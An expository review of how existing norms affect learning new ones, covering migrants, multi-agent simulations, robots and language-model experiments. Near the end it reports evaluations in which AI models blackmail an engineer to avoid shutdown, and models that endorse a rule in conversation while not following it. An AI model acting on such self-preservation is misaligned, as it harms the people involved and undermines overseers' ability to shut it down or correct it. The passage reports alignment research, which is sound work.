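The learning rule that Hertz used shows how these two claims differ. Suppose a norm always holds, each observation moves a newcomer's estimate 30% of the way towards 1, and she has learned the norm when her estimate reaches 0.9. If a similar norm at home gives her a starting estimate of 0.8, she needs two observations. If she has no expectation, she starts at 0.5 and needs five. If her old norms suggest the opposite and she starts at 0.1, she needs seven. If mental conflict also halved her learning rate while her error was above 0.5, she would need nine. Slow learning of very foreign norms is therefore weak evidence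 for mental conflict, because the starting point alone would cause some of the delay.

Where people come from may also affect how they learn new norms. Some societies are tight, meaning they have many strict norms and punish deviance, and others are loose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people from tight societies watch themselves and others more closely and so detect new norms more easily. This would improve their procedure for learning norms. But they have probably also practised their old norms more consistently, which could make those norms interfere more with new ones, so they might learn faster or slower overall.

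Research on expatriates uses two measures that seem relevant to whether old norms help people learn new ones faster, though even a strong correlation between either measure and adjustment would not show that they do. The first is cultural distance, an index of how much two countries differ, for example in their values. If people adjust better to less distant countries, the content of their old norms may be helping them. The second is earlier stays abroad. Somebody who has settled in two foreign countries may have learned how to find out what people expect in a third.

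Distant countries tend to have unfamiliar languages, and a newcomer who can't understand a complaint won't learn from it. Motives also differ, since somebody who chose a country because she admires it will try harder than somebody whose employer sent her. Selection affects the evidence on earlier stays in particular, because people who coped well the first time are more likely to go abroad again. Experienced expatriates may therefore include more good learners even if their experience taught them nothing. Selection can also hide a real effect of distance if mainly confident people with a talent for languages move far away.

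Distance also changes how much there is to learn. Suppose two migrants each learn five norms a week. One has moved to a neighbouring country and has 20 norms to learn, and the other has moved across the world and has 60. After four weeks, the first has learned all 20 and the second has learned a third of hers. The first will probably feel better adjusted, although both learned at the same speed.

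Researchers usually measure adjustment by asking people how comfortable they feel with life, work and the local people. Housing, food, climate and friendships all influence the answers. A migrant may feel at ease while breaking norms without noticing, and may feel worse after learning to read disapproving faces. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers don't know how norm learning affects migrants' psychological adjustment, and they ask for studies that follow migrants over time.

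A study of migrants could compare how quickly the same person learns different norms. Before she leaves, researchers would sort the new country's norms into those that resemble her own, those that contradict them and those with no counterpart. They would then count how many observations or corrections she needed to learn each norm. Her language skills, motives and talent would be the same for all three kinds, so they could not by themselves explain why she learned one kind faster. The researchers would still have to match the norms for difficulty and for how often she encountered them. They could do this by choosing migrants from two countries with different norms, so that a norm familiar to one group was foreign to the other.

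## Simulated agents and robots with explicit norms

The three-group experiment is much easier to run with simulated agents than with migrants, because the designer can choose which norms each agent knows at the start.

A 2012 computer science study tested something close to this question. Its agents used Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps probabilities for how its surroundings work and revises them as it acts and collects rewards. An agent first learned the values of normative actions in one environment and, once confident about them, stored them as prior knowledge. It then moved to an environment with different settings, where the researchers looked at how quickly it found the best policy, meaning the best choice of action for each situation. Agents with this prior knowledge found the best policy sooner, especially in the early stages of learning.

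A better starting point would give the agents an early advantage even if they learned no more from each observation. They also carried over beliefs about how the environment works, not only beliefs about norms, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with norms. A researcher could separate the two effects by training some agents in an environment that works the same way but has unrelated norms. Storing only confident beliefs also doesn't protect agents when a new environment has different norms, because a wrong expectation does more harm when a learner holds it more firmly.

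### Practice at enforcing rules

In other simulations, all the agents in a community are learning at the same time. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports that such agents learn to obey and enforce a useful rule better if their group also has a pointless one. The numbers below come from its preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020).

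Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a grid for 1,000 steps and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry is worth 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam at each other. When a beam hits, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35.

Some populations had no rules, some had a taboo on berries of the poisonous colour, and some had a taboo on a harmless colour as well. Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a colour change that only the other agents could see. An agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.

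With these payoffs, agents have little reason to obey a taboo before others have learned to enforce it. Ignoring the poison, an agent gains 4 points from a taboo berry and loses 35 when it is hit, so eating the berry gains points on average unless it leads to a hit more than 11% of the time. Enforcement also takes skill, because an agent gains points on average from hitting others only if more than 57% of its hits land on marked agents. Its average gain per hit is 15h − 20(1 − h), where h is the share of hits that land on marked agents.

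During training, all populations first stopped hitting unmarked agents. In populations with a taboo, agents then hit marked agents more often as they got better at punishing, and less often as they stopped eating the taboo berries. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with two taboos at first ate more taboo berries and punished each other more than agents with one. Later both numbers fell faster and reached a lower level than with one taboo, even though twice as many colours were forbidden.

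The benefit for the group's total points was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten intervals, and populations with two taboos earned reliably more than those with one taboo in only the third and fourth. Enforcing a pointless rule loses points, since even a justified hit loses the group 20. A more lasting difference was that some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those with two did not.

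Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice, since a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn how to punish. Consistent with this, the benefit tended to be larger when more agents shared the grid, and when more colours or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. However, it did not rise steadily with any of these factors.

Practice at punishing is different from help from a norm the agent already has. Both taboos were in force from the first step, so neither was an earlier norm that could have helped agents learn the other. The agents also didn't need to know either taboo to enforce it, because breaking either one caused the same change of colour, which showed them whom to hit.

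Moreover, Köster and colleagues measured learning in time steps. Agents with two taboos saw more violations per step early on, so they may have needed just as many violations as the others to learn the same thing. They may therefore not have been faster under the definition of learning speed, which counts observations.

A researcher could test this by having populations learn the harmless taboo first and then replacing it with the poisonous one. If they learned the new taboo faster than populations with no earlier rule, their skill at punishing would have carried over. But this test wouldn't distinguish each agent's skill from the quality of the group's enforcement. Moving a single experienced agent into a group that already enforces a new taboo could separate the two.

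Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield had earlier proposed another benefit of pointless rules in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material payoff to any other agent. In their model, a group announces a set of rules and relies on its members to punish violations voluntarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules cost nothing, and they simulate the case where following the rules and punishing violations is costly. Silly rules help by giving members more chances to check whether the group still enforces its important rules.

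Suppose a new care worker is initially 50% sure that people in the home enforce their rules, and each reaction she sees to a violation doubles the odds that they do. She needs to see four reactions to be more than 90% sure. If somebody breaks an important rule once every ten days, this takes forty days. If people also break trivial rules about cups and chairs every other day, she sees four reactions in about a week.

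She learns whether this community reacts to violations, but she can't infer the content of its next rule from that. Knowing this still makes later evidence more informative. Once she knows that people here object to violations, she can take their silence as a sign that she has done nothing wrong.

### Inferring norms from what others give up

The berry-eating agents use neural networks that turn what they see into actions, without representing any norm as such. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents instead hold an explicit list of possible norms, with a probability for each. Their environment is a grid with apple orchards, marked territories and a river, and apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier.

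The researchers generated the list's 68 candidates from a few templates. A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not step onto a square that has apples and is in another agent's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. When more than 30% of the river is dirty, for instance, agents in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

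To judge a candidate norm, the learner assumes that no other norm is in force. It calculates the value of each available action to the agent it is watching, including what that agent would lose by breaking the norm. It takes the probability of each action to be proportional to e raised to the power of this value, so more valuable actions are more likely. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the candidate's probability based on what the agent did.

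Suppose an agent walks past an apple on a neighbour's land. Eating the apple is worth 1 point, walking on is worth 0, and violating a norm against eating it loses 3 points. Without the norm, the agent walks on with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. With the norm, eating is worth −2, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Seeing the agent walk on multiplies a learner's odds that the norm exists by 3.3, so a learner that starts at 5% is 95% sure after five such observations. Seeing an agent eat the apple divides the odds by six.

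Unlike most human observers, these agents can learn a prohibition by watching others comply, because they know what the others want. To learn an obligation, they depend on seeing what happens when it is triggered. For example, when the river gets dirty, the cleaner leaves its apples and heads for the water. This is strong evidence of an obligation, but it appears only occasionally.

In the main experiment, a newcomer that gave every norm a low probability joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, where the newcomer's confidence averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the norm didn't exist.

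Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast these 300 steps with the millions that learners without a model of their environment need. Much of the difference comes from the designers giving the newcomer such a model, knowledge of what the others wanted and a short list of candidate norms that included the right ones. None of these is a norm the newcomer already had, so the comparison is little evidence of whether existing norms help.

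The researchers also varied the number of norms that the experienced agents followed. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures:

| Norms in force | Share of these that the newcomer learned | Share of its learned norms that were real | False norms it believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% | about 9 |
| 2 | 82% | 12% | about 12 |
| 3 | 83% | 18% | about 11 |
| 4 | 83% | 22% | about 12 |
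| 5 | 83% | 32% | about 9 |

Newcomers seem to learn better in groups with more norms, but the third column rises mainly because those groups had more real norms to find. Newcomers ended up with roughly ten false norms regardless of how many real ones there were. The jump in the second column can't mean that one norm helped the newcomer infer another, because these agents treat each norm separately.

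With five norms in force, the newcomer judged about 58 of the 68 candidates correctly. An agent that believed in no norms would have judged 63 correctly. This comparison slightly understates what the newcomer learned, because some of its false norms were close variants of real ones, such as a duty to clean at 40% dirt instead of 30%. Others were real mistakes. For instance, newcomers concluded that nobody may move while more than 55% of the river is dirty. They had never seen anyone move in those conditions, because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty.

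A learner that connected its norms could have avoided this mistake. Once it knew about the duty to clean, it could have explained why the river stayed clean without a second norm. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, if a care worker knows that the cups decide the order, and the oldest resident happens to be served first three days in a row, she can attribute this to the cups instead of inferring a rule about age. Old norms can thus help a learner by accounting for behaviour that would otherwise look like evidence for a new one. The Bayesian calculations for the trolley left this out because they assumed that exactly one of the eight rules was true.

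Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write that shared norms allow newcomers to learn rapidly, meaning norms that the group holds. The newcomer brings none of its own. To measure the effects of both the group's norms and the newcomer's, an experimenter could send newcomers with and without norms into groups that share norms and groups that don't.

In a further simulation, the norms novices learned depended on the group around them. Six agents aged and died, and novices replaced them. A lifespan of 50 steps was enough to pass on the prohibition against taking too many apples, which five other agents demonstrated to each novice. Obligations sometimes died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a novice could learn it from only one older agent. That agent was also a poor model, because agents who were unsure of the norms resampled which ones to follow every ten steps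 and often dropped an obligation halfway through. Three novices with no experienced agents to learn from did converge on a common set of norms, but many of these were silly.

### A learner without priors

The two agents that Sarathy and colleagues moved from a library into a boardroom start without prior probabilities. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that distinguishes no evidence from mixed evidence. Each possible norm gets an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the gap between the upper end and 1 is the support against it. The interval runs from 0 to 1 when the agent knows nothing about a norm, and is narrow and near the middle when there is strong evidence on both sides.

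When new evidence arrives, the agent updates both ends of the interval by the same rule:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value according to the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. In the simplest case, a person who says an action is permissible contributes 1 for both ends, and a person who denies it contributes 0. If p₂ is 0.1, the lower end rises from 0 to 0.1 after one person says yes, to 0.19 after two, and passes 0.9 after 22.

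Old norms interfere with new ones differently here than in a Bayesian learner. Suppose one agent is convinced that talking is permissible and has the interval 0.9 to 1, while another knows nothing and has the interval 0 to 1. Both meet people who all say that talking is not permissible. The upper end starts at 1 for both agents and falls by a tenth of its current value with each answer. It takes 22 answers to fall below 0.1 in both cases, so the old belief causes no delay by this measure.

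Old norms don't help with other norms either. Sarathy and colleagues deliberately left out any data about using computers in the boardroom. By the end of the run, the agent that always knew which room it was in had learned norms for five other actions in the boardroom, and that using computers is permissible in the library. Its interval for computers in the boardroom was still 0 to 1. A person who knows that talking, reading and drinking are allowed in a boardroom would surely guess that using a laptop is too.

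The framework could support such guesses because the learner treats one person's answers about all the actions as a single unit. It could record, for example, that people who forbid talking also forbid yelling, a case Sarathy and colleagues say their format can capture. The drawback is the large number of possible combinations of answers, which is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, for 14 actions. Sarathy and colleagues do not report an experiment in which the agent uses such a connection to learn another norm faster.

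### A robot that learns who owns what

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a system in which stored norms do affect later learning. (Tan is the same person as Zhi-Xuan of the apple simulation.) Their Baxter robot handles objects on a table and must learn which ones it may pick up, collect or throw away. It stores general norms, such as a ban on throwing away owned objects, along with permissions for individual objects and the probability that each person owns each object.

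The robot can learn a norm from a person who states it or generalise one from examples. When somebody forbids it to throw away a particular block, it looks for a rule that covers that block and as few permitted cases as possible. It narrows the rule when somebody allows an action that the rule would forbid.

Suppose the robot has a rule against throwing away owned objects and thinks there is a 50% chance that a mug belongs to Casey, the only possible owner. Somebody then tells it not to throw the mug away. If no other rule the robot has could explain the instruction, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Casey owns the mug to 100%. But if the mug is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red objects, it would expect the same instruction whether or not Casey owned the mug, so the probability stays at 50%. This is another example of explaining away, in which one stored norm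 limits what the robot can infer from another.

In both cases the robot learns about the mug but does not yet learn a new norm. Knowing the mug's owner could help it learn one, because it might notice that all the objects it may not move belong to Casey. Tan and colleagues deliberately ruled this out. When the robot generalises to new rules, it ignores owners that it inferred from its rules, because the rules could otherwise end up confirming themselves. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents one ownership norm from helping the robot learn the next in this way.

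Stored norms can even delay learning. When an instruction contradicts the robot's rules, either the object has an owner the robot doesn't know about or a rule is missing. The robot looks for a new rule only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules. It therefore needs four conflicting permissions to start looking if 30 earlier ones fit its rules, and eleven if 90 did. The more the robot's experience has confirmed its old norms, the longer it takes to start learning a new one from examples, although a person can avoid the delay by stating the norm. Tan and colleagues chose the threshold as a workaround because they had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to rules.

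They also compared robots with and without rules in a simulation with 20 blocks and three people. The robot was told who owned half the blocks and what it was allowed to do with those blocks, and then predicted who owned the rest. It was right in 90.4% of cases when it made no inferences from rules, 89.7% when it learned the rules from the permissions, and 89.6% when it had the correct rules from the start. Having the norms in advance therefore did not improve its predictions. But the norms could add little in this test, because the robot was told the owners as well as the permissions. The test also measured how well the robot predicted ownership, not whether it learned a new norm.

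In another test, the robot started without any norms and had to throw away every object it was allowed to. It made 6.3 mistakes on average with 20 objects, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was permissible. Tan and colleagues don't report repeating this test with a robot that already knew one of the norms. Counting that robot's mistakes on the other norms would have come close to the decisive experiment.

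### From single actions to general norms

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) have an agent learn norms from other agents' behaviour at two levels. The agents are shoppers in a simulated supermarket, who should, for example, pay before leaving and avoid bumping into each other. The learner watches shoppers who obey the norms and records what they do at each position in the store. If they all take the same action, the learner treats it as obligatory. If they differ, it treats each action it has seen as permissible. In both cases, it avoids all other actions.

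For the walk to the shopping baskets, the learner found an obligatory action at 278 of the 349 relevant positions, so it had to choose at only a fifth of them. It reached the baskets almost every time from the first practice episode. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which had to discover the norms through penalties, needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well.

But the first learner had already watched 1,000 walks to the baskets, while the other had watched none. Most of its obligations also weren't norms, since no shopper would object if another turned left at the cereal instead of right. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may mistake the best action for an obligatory one. Their result shows that restrictions can make a task quicker to learn, but it doesn't show whether existing norms make new norms quicker to learn.

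At the higher level, the learner compares whole shopping trips. It looks for positions that two shoppers both visited and for facts that changed between one shared position and the next. In the experiment, one shopper bought chicken and the other lettuce, but both picked up a basket, put food in it, paid and left. The learner concluded that a shopper must do each of these things at some point. These general norms mention no positions, so they could also hold in a store with a different layout.

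Scheutz and Little describe a learner that looks for a shared position with an obligatory action, so its specific norms would help it find the general ones. But their printed algorithm takes only the observed trips as input, so it would reach the same general norms if the learner had stored no specific ones.

Comparing so few trips can also lead the learner to infer norms that don't exist. If half of all shoppers buy milk, two randomly chosen shoppers will both buy it a quarter of the time, and the learner may conclude that buying milk is obligatory. With ten shoppers, the chance that all buy it is about 0.1%.

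The learner turns a specific norm from an obligation into a permission after seeing a single norm-abiding shopper act differently, so one observation is enough to correct a mistaken obligation. But the algorithm never turns a permission back into an obligation. For example, shoppers might be allowed to pass an aisle on either side in one store but have to keep left in another with the same layout. A learner that brought its records from the first store to the second would never learn the stricter norm, however many shoppers it watched.

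Scheutz and Little leave transfer between environments to future work, and their simulation would be a good place to study it. In a second store, customers might also have to weigh their vegetables before they pay. A learner that already had the general norms of the first store would know that shoppers fill a basket and later pay, so it could look for anything new between these two steps. The experimenter could count how many trips the learner had to watch before it learned the weighing norm, and compare that number with the results for the usual two control groups.

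Olson's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, deals with what people say instead of what they do. It includes a calculus in which norms about a general kind of behaviour also apply to more specific kinds, unless another statement creates an exception. If a cook tells a kitchen robot not to cook, the robot can derive several norms from that one statement, such as not to boil or fry anything. If the cook later tells it to boil some water, the two statements conflict, and the robot must work out which one applies to boiling. When an obligation conflicts with a broader prohibition, the outcome depends on the order of the statements, so an earlier norm can affect how the robot interprets a later one. This inheritance wouldn't help a robot with the residents' cups, because no more general norm implies that a cup holds a place in a queue.

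Olson also uses Dempster-Shafer theory to combine many people's statements, taking into account how ambiguous and how reliable they are. The machine checks the norms it finds against a set of moral axioms before adopting any of them. A copy without the axioms could learn just as fast what the same people believe and still end up following different norms, so compliance is a poor measure of learning for such a machine, as it is for children.

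## Language models learning unfamiliar norms

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text from a vast collection of human writing. They absorb far more norms this way than the simulated agents and robots started with, and they can usually explain how to behave in a library or a restaurant. If knowing many norms makes a new one quicker to learn, these models should quickly learn a norm they can't have read about. Most tests of their social knowledge cover familiar norms, so they don't test this prediction. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 norms invented for the purpose.

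### A café with a hidden norm

NormGym is a simulated world laid out as a grid of squares. The language model controls a newcomer in a café, and scripts control five to nine other figures. Each figure has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving through a door, and on each turn it moves one square or waits. A hidden norm applies to everybody, and all but one of the scripted figures obey it. A figure that breaks the norm can still make its move, but a red X appears beside it for one turn. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it also loses 20 points, twice what it gains from an errand, so it never gains by breaking the norm. The norms are arbitrary, like the silly rules in the simulations with berries.

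The model has 200 turns to learn the norm. On each turn it sees a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then fix its final guess and test the model with it three times in the café and three times in another place, such as a bank or a library. The model passes a test if it finishes both errands without a violation. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer that takes it fails every time.

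The table shows the share of café tests passed. The last column covers only 25 of the norms.

| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Everybody leaves through the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody moves on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
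| Coordination (16) | The queue bends one step to the left at the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation (11) | At most two figures may be in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All (50) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 24.0% of the café tests, and none of four smaller models passed more than 4%. Opus 5 did almost as well in the other places, at 51.3%, so most of what it had learned did not depend on the layout of the café. It completed 95.7% of its errands, so when it failed a test, it had usually broken the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol passed twice as many tests when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so it could follow most of the norms but often failed to learn them.

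The human figure counts the best attempt at each norm rather than the average. Fifty people tried two norms each, or about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people can solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. If everyone had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time. The average person may therefore be better or worse than Opus 5 at learning these norms.

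The results don't show whether it helps models if a norm resembles a human one. An oddly shaped queue differs from an ordinary one only in its shape, since newcomers still join at the back, wait and move up. Procedure norms, such as never moving twice in a row, have few counterparts in human life. Opus 5 did better on queues than on procedure norms, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on queues. The families of norms also differ in other ways, such as how many other figures a newcomer must keep track of.

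### How the guesses changed

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each guess against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 turns and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Li and colleagues suspect that the models settled too early on incomplete beliefs.

GPT-5.6 Sol rated the models, including itself. Thirty people checked 300 of its ratings and agreed with about 70%, but they had first seen each rating and the reasons given for it, which probably made them more likely to agree.

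The curves come close to measuring learning speed, but turns differ in how much evidence they provide. On one turn the newcomer may see several figures leave through the same door, and on the next it may see nothing useful. An average curve also combines runs in which the model found the norm with runs in which it never did. If a model stops improving, it may be overconfident in its first idea or bad at using evidence, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

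The models' final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. Of the rules Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions, and another 29% repeated the instructions. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a special route to the exit and several areas to avoid. The newcomers in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchards had a similar problem.

Some false rules may come from norms that a model already knows. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had mastered, after giving all the scripted figures an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the norms but did worse on two that forbid the use of a certain door. For one of these, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. It could have read about both customs, and they explained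 the pauses well enough to mislead it. This is a single case, but it shows how knowing many norms could slow a learner down by offering too many familiar explanations.

### Learning from one's own violations

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after they had seen others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Between turns 40 and 96, other figures made 173 such moves without receiving a red X, but the model revised its conclusion only after it received a red X itself. Every violation in NormGym brings a red X, so any one of those moves refuted the conclusion, although the instructions didn't tell the model that every violation is sanctioned.

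Seeing others comply with a norm can also be strong evidence for it. Suppose the norm is to leave through the left door, and figures without such a norm would use the three doors equally often. Each exit through the left door is then three times as probable under this norm as under a norm unrelated to doors. A Bayesian learner that started with all 50 norms equally likely would be more than 90% sure after about six exits, without breaking the norm once. Most of the human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own violations. A care worker who learned as the models do would learn most of the residents' norms only after breaking them herself and offending the residents.

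Part of this difference may come from the memory that Li and colleagues gave the models. It contained the last ten turns, with everybody's positions, and up to five older turns on which the model itself had received a red X. It did not record other figures' sanctions, which appeared only in the picture for the current turn, so another figure's violation stayed in memory only if the model had mentioned it in its reasoning or guess. The models might learn more from others if the memory recorded all sanctions in the same way.

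### Networks that start without norms

Li and colleagues also trained neural networks that had no earlier training on text. Each network trained on a single norm for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as a language model had. Simple networks passed 8.0% of the café tests, and networks better suited to spatial patterns passed 12.7%. Both kinds passed 2.0% of the tests in other places.

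The language models differ from the networks in many ways besides having read about norms, so those norms may not explain the language models' lead. They had already learned what doors and errands are, and they can read instructions, state a guess in words and apply it in a new place. The networks had to learn even basic actions, such as walking to the counter, from rewards.

The penalties also discouraged the networks from moving. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed nearly all their errands in the café. With the penalties, they completed only 11% to 16%, spent more than half their turns waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests did nothing but wait. Their low scores are therefore partly due to unfinished errands rather than a failure to learn the norm.

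The smaller language models' results suggest that training on text about norms is not enough. These models were also trained on large amounts of human writing, but two of the four passed no tests, and the other two passed fewer café tests than the networks did. To isolate the effect of existing norms, a researcher would have to compare models that differ only in the norms they have learned, for instance by removing passages about norms from one model's training text. This would be difficult because norms are implicit in most stories and conversations.

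### Training on related norms

It is easier to give a model additional norms. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate copy for each family, using seven to eleven norms, and each copy then had to learn four or five new ones of the same kind. One copy, for example, was trained on eleven shapes of queue and then had to discover five others.

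In theory, such practice could save a learner many observations. If each observation doubles the odds of the true norm, as in the trolley example, a learner that considers 1,000 possible rules needs 14 observations to be 90% sure, while one that knows the norm must be one of 16 queue shapes needs 8.

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of training. In each, the model received a record of events in the café and had to use it to answer a question or choose a move.

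| What the model practised | Tests passed | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing permitted moves | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging whether another figure's move breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing moves and judging others | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best model passed seven of 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The model that had only practised choosing moves passed one, although it completed almost as many errands. Better navigation therefore can't explain the difference, but six additional passes are weak evidence.

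The models had learned more than these results suggest. After a model had practised judging moves under related norms, Li and colleagues showed it a record of events under one of the new norms and asked whether the next move would break that norm. It was right in 79.9% of cases, compared with 53.4% before training and 50% for guessing. Practice with related norms therefore helped the model interpret evidence about unfamiliar norms when somebody else collected the evidence and asked the question. It helped much less when the model had to find the norm by itself over 200 turns and then act on it. Even after training, the models hardly changed their guesses when they saw other figures comply or receive sanctions.

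This experiment compares learners that have related norms with learners that have none, but it has no group with unrelated norms. Li and colleagues could add one using the norms they already have, for example by training a copy of the model on queues and testing it on doors. Three of the four kinds of training also began by having the model imitate successful runs by other models, which may have taught it how to play the game. Finally, the test measures accuracy after 200 turns, not learning speed.

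### From one culture's norms to another's

A language model trained on one culture and tested on others is in a similar position to a person who moves abroad and brings the norms of home. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models trained on a small set of examples from one Arab country became 2–5% more accurate, on average, on questions about everyday knowledge in other Arab countries. The researchers attribute this to a broader understanding of Arab culture. Some of the gain could also come from practice with the question format.

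Training on one culture can also make a model's answers worse. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) describes models that trained on one culture's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and then answered for several cultures. The training compromised the results across cultures. The models did not preserve even the perspective of the culture they had trained on, where a model that had learned the culture's values should do best. The paper calls this cultural interference.

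What a model learns about a culture can carry over from one language to another. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), models trained in English also gave answers closer to those of survey respondents when the questions were in the culture's own language. The models were reusing content, since only the language changed.

All these results concern generalisation, not speed, and the questions cover general knowledge and values as well as norms.

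### Reading about values before practising them

Developers train a language model first on general text and later on examples of how an assistant should behave. Some add a stage in between, in which they train the model on documents that describe and explain the values it should have. No set of examples can cover every situation, and these developers hope the documents will guide the model in the rest. In a Bayesian account of this training, the documents would supply the prior.

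Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. A charter determines who gets each voyage, for example by favouring crews that have had few voyages that year. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and a control group read unrelated text. The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 example assignments.

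In one experiment, the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fitted both following the charter and seeking profit. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where these motives led to different choices. What the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, learned from the same examples depended on what it had read. It followed the charter in 90% of cases if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% if it had read about profit.

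This influence was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one in the documents. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the model that had read about the charter, and cheapest choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other model. Although the first model now seldom followed the charter in its choices, it endorsed the charter in conversation as often as before. It could also describe the norm and state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

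A Bayesian learner would also have changed its conclusion. Examples that fit both motives are no evidence for either, however many there are. Only the 164 examples distinguished between the motives, and if each had doubled the odds, ten would have been enough to overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. The documents may therefore have taught the model a lot, because a few clear examples can overturn even a strong prior. That is a problem for developers if those examples are mistakes.

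Norms that language models learn in the first and longest stage of training may be harder to displace. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist later training and revert to tendencies they acquired from general text. If so, old norms could make conflicting new ones slower to learn.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but never practised. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, while the examples required only five. On the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

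The models had read about the two clauses, so their improvement shows that they used content they already had. Models with and without the documents both fully learned the five practised clauses, so their final scores don't show which learned faster. Baines and colleagues could find out by testing the models after every few hundred examples.

Practising some rules can even make a model less likely to follow others. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The models read descriptions of eight rules and practised four of them. As they practised, models of every size tested used the other four less and less. They may have learned from the examples that the missing rules didn't apply. The rules of a programming language are not norms in the sense used here, but the same could happen when a machine learns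 only some of a community's norms from examples.

Anthropic has had better results with documents about values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained some models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts did not deal with blackmail specifically. In another experiment, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage during later reinforcement learning, though this may reflect only a better starting point.

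Kutasov and colleagues also compared how much training a model needs, which is closer to a measure of learning speed. Training on about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma had the same effect with only 3 million tokens. But the models had the same norms before this training, so the difference came from the new examples, not from earlier norms.

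The model's explanations probably made the conversations more informative. Training on examples similar to the test scenarios reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15% when the AI in them only behaved well, and to about 3% when it also discussed its values. A care worker might likewise learn more from a colleague who explains why the order depends on the cups than from one who only points at them.

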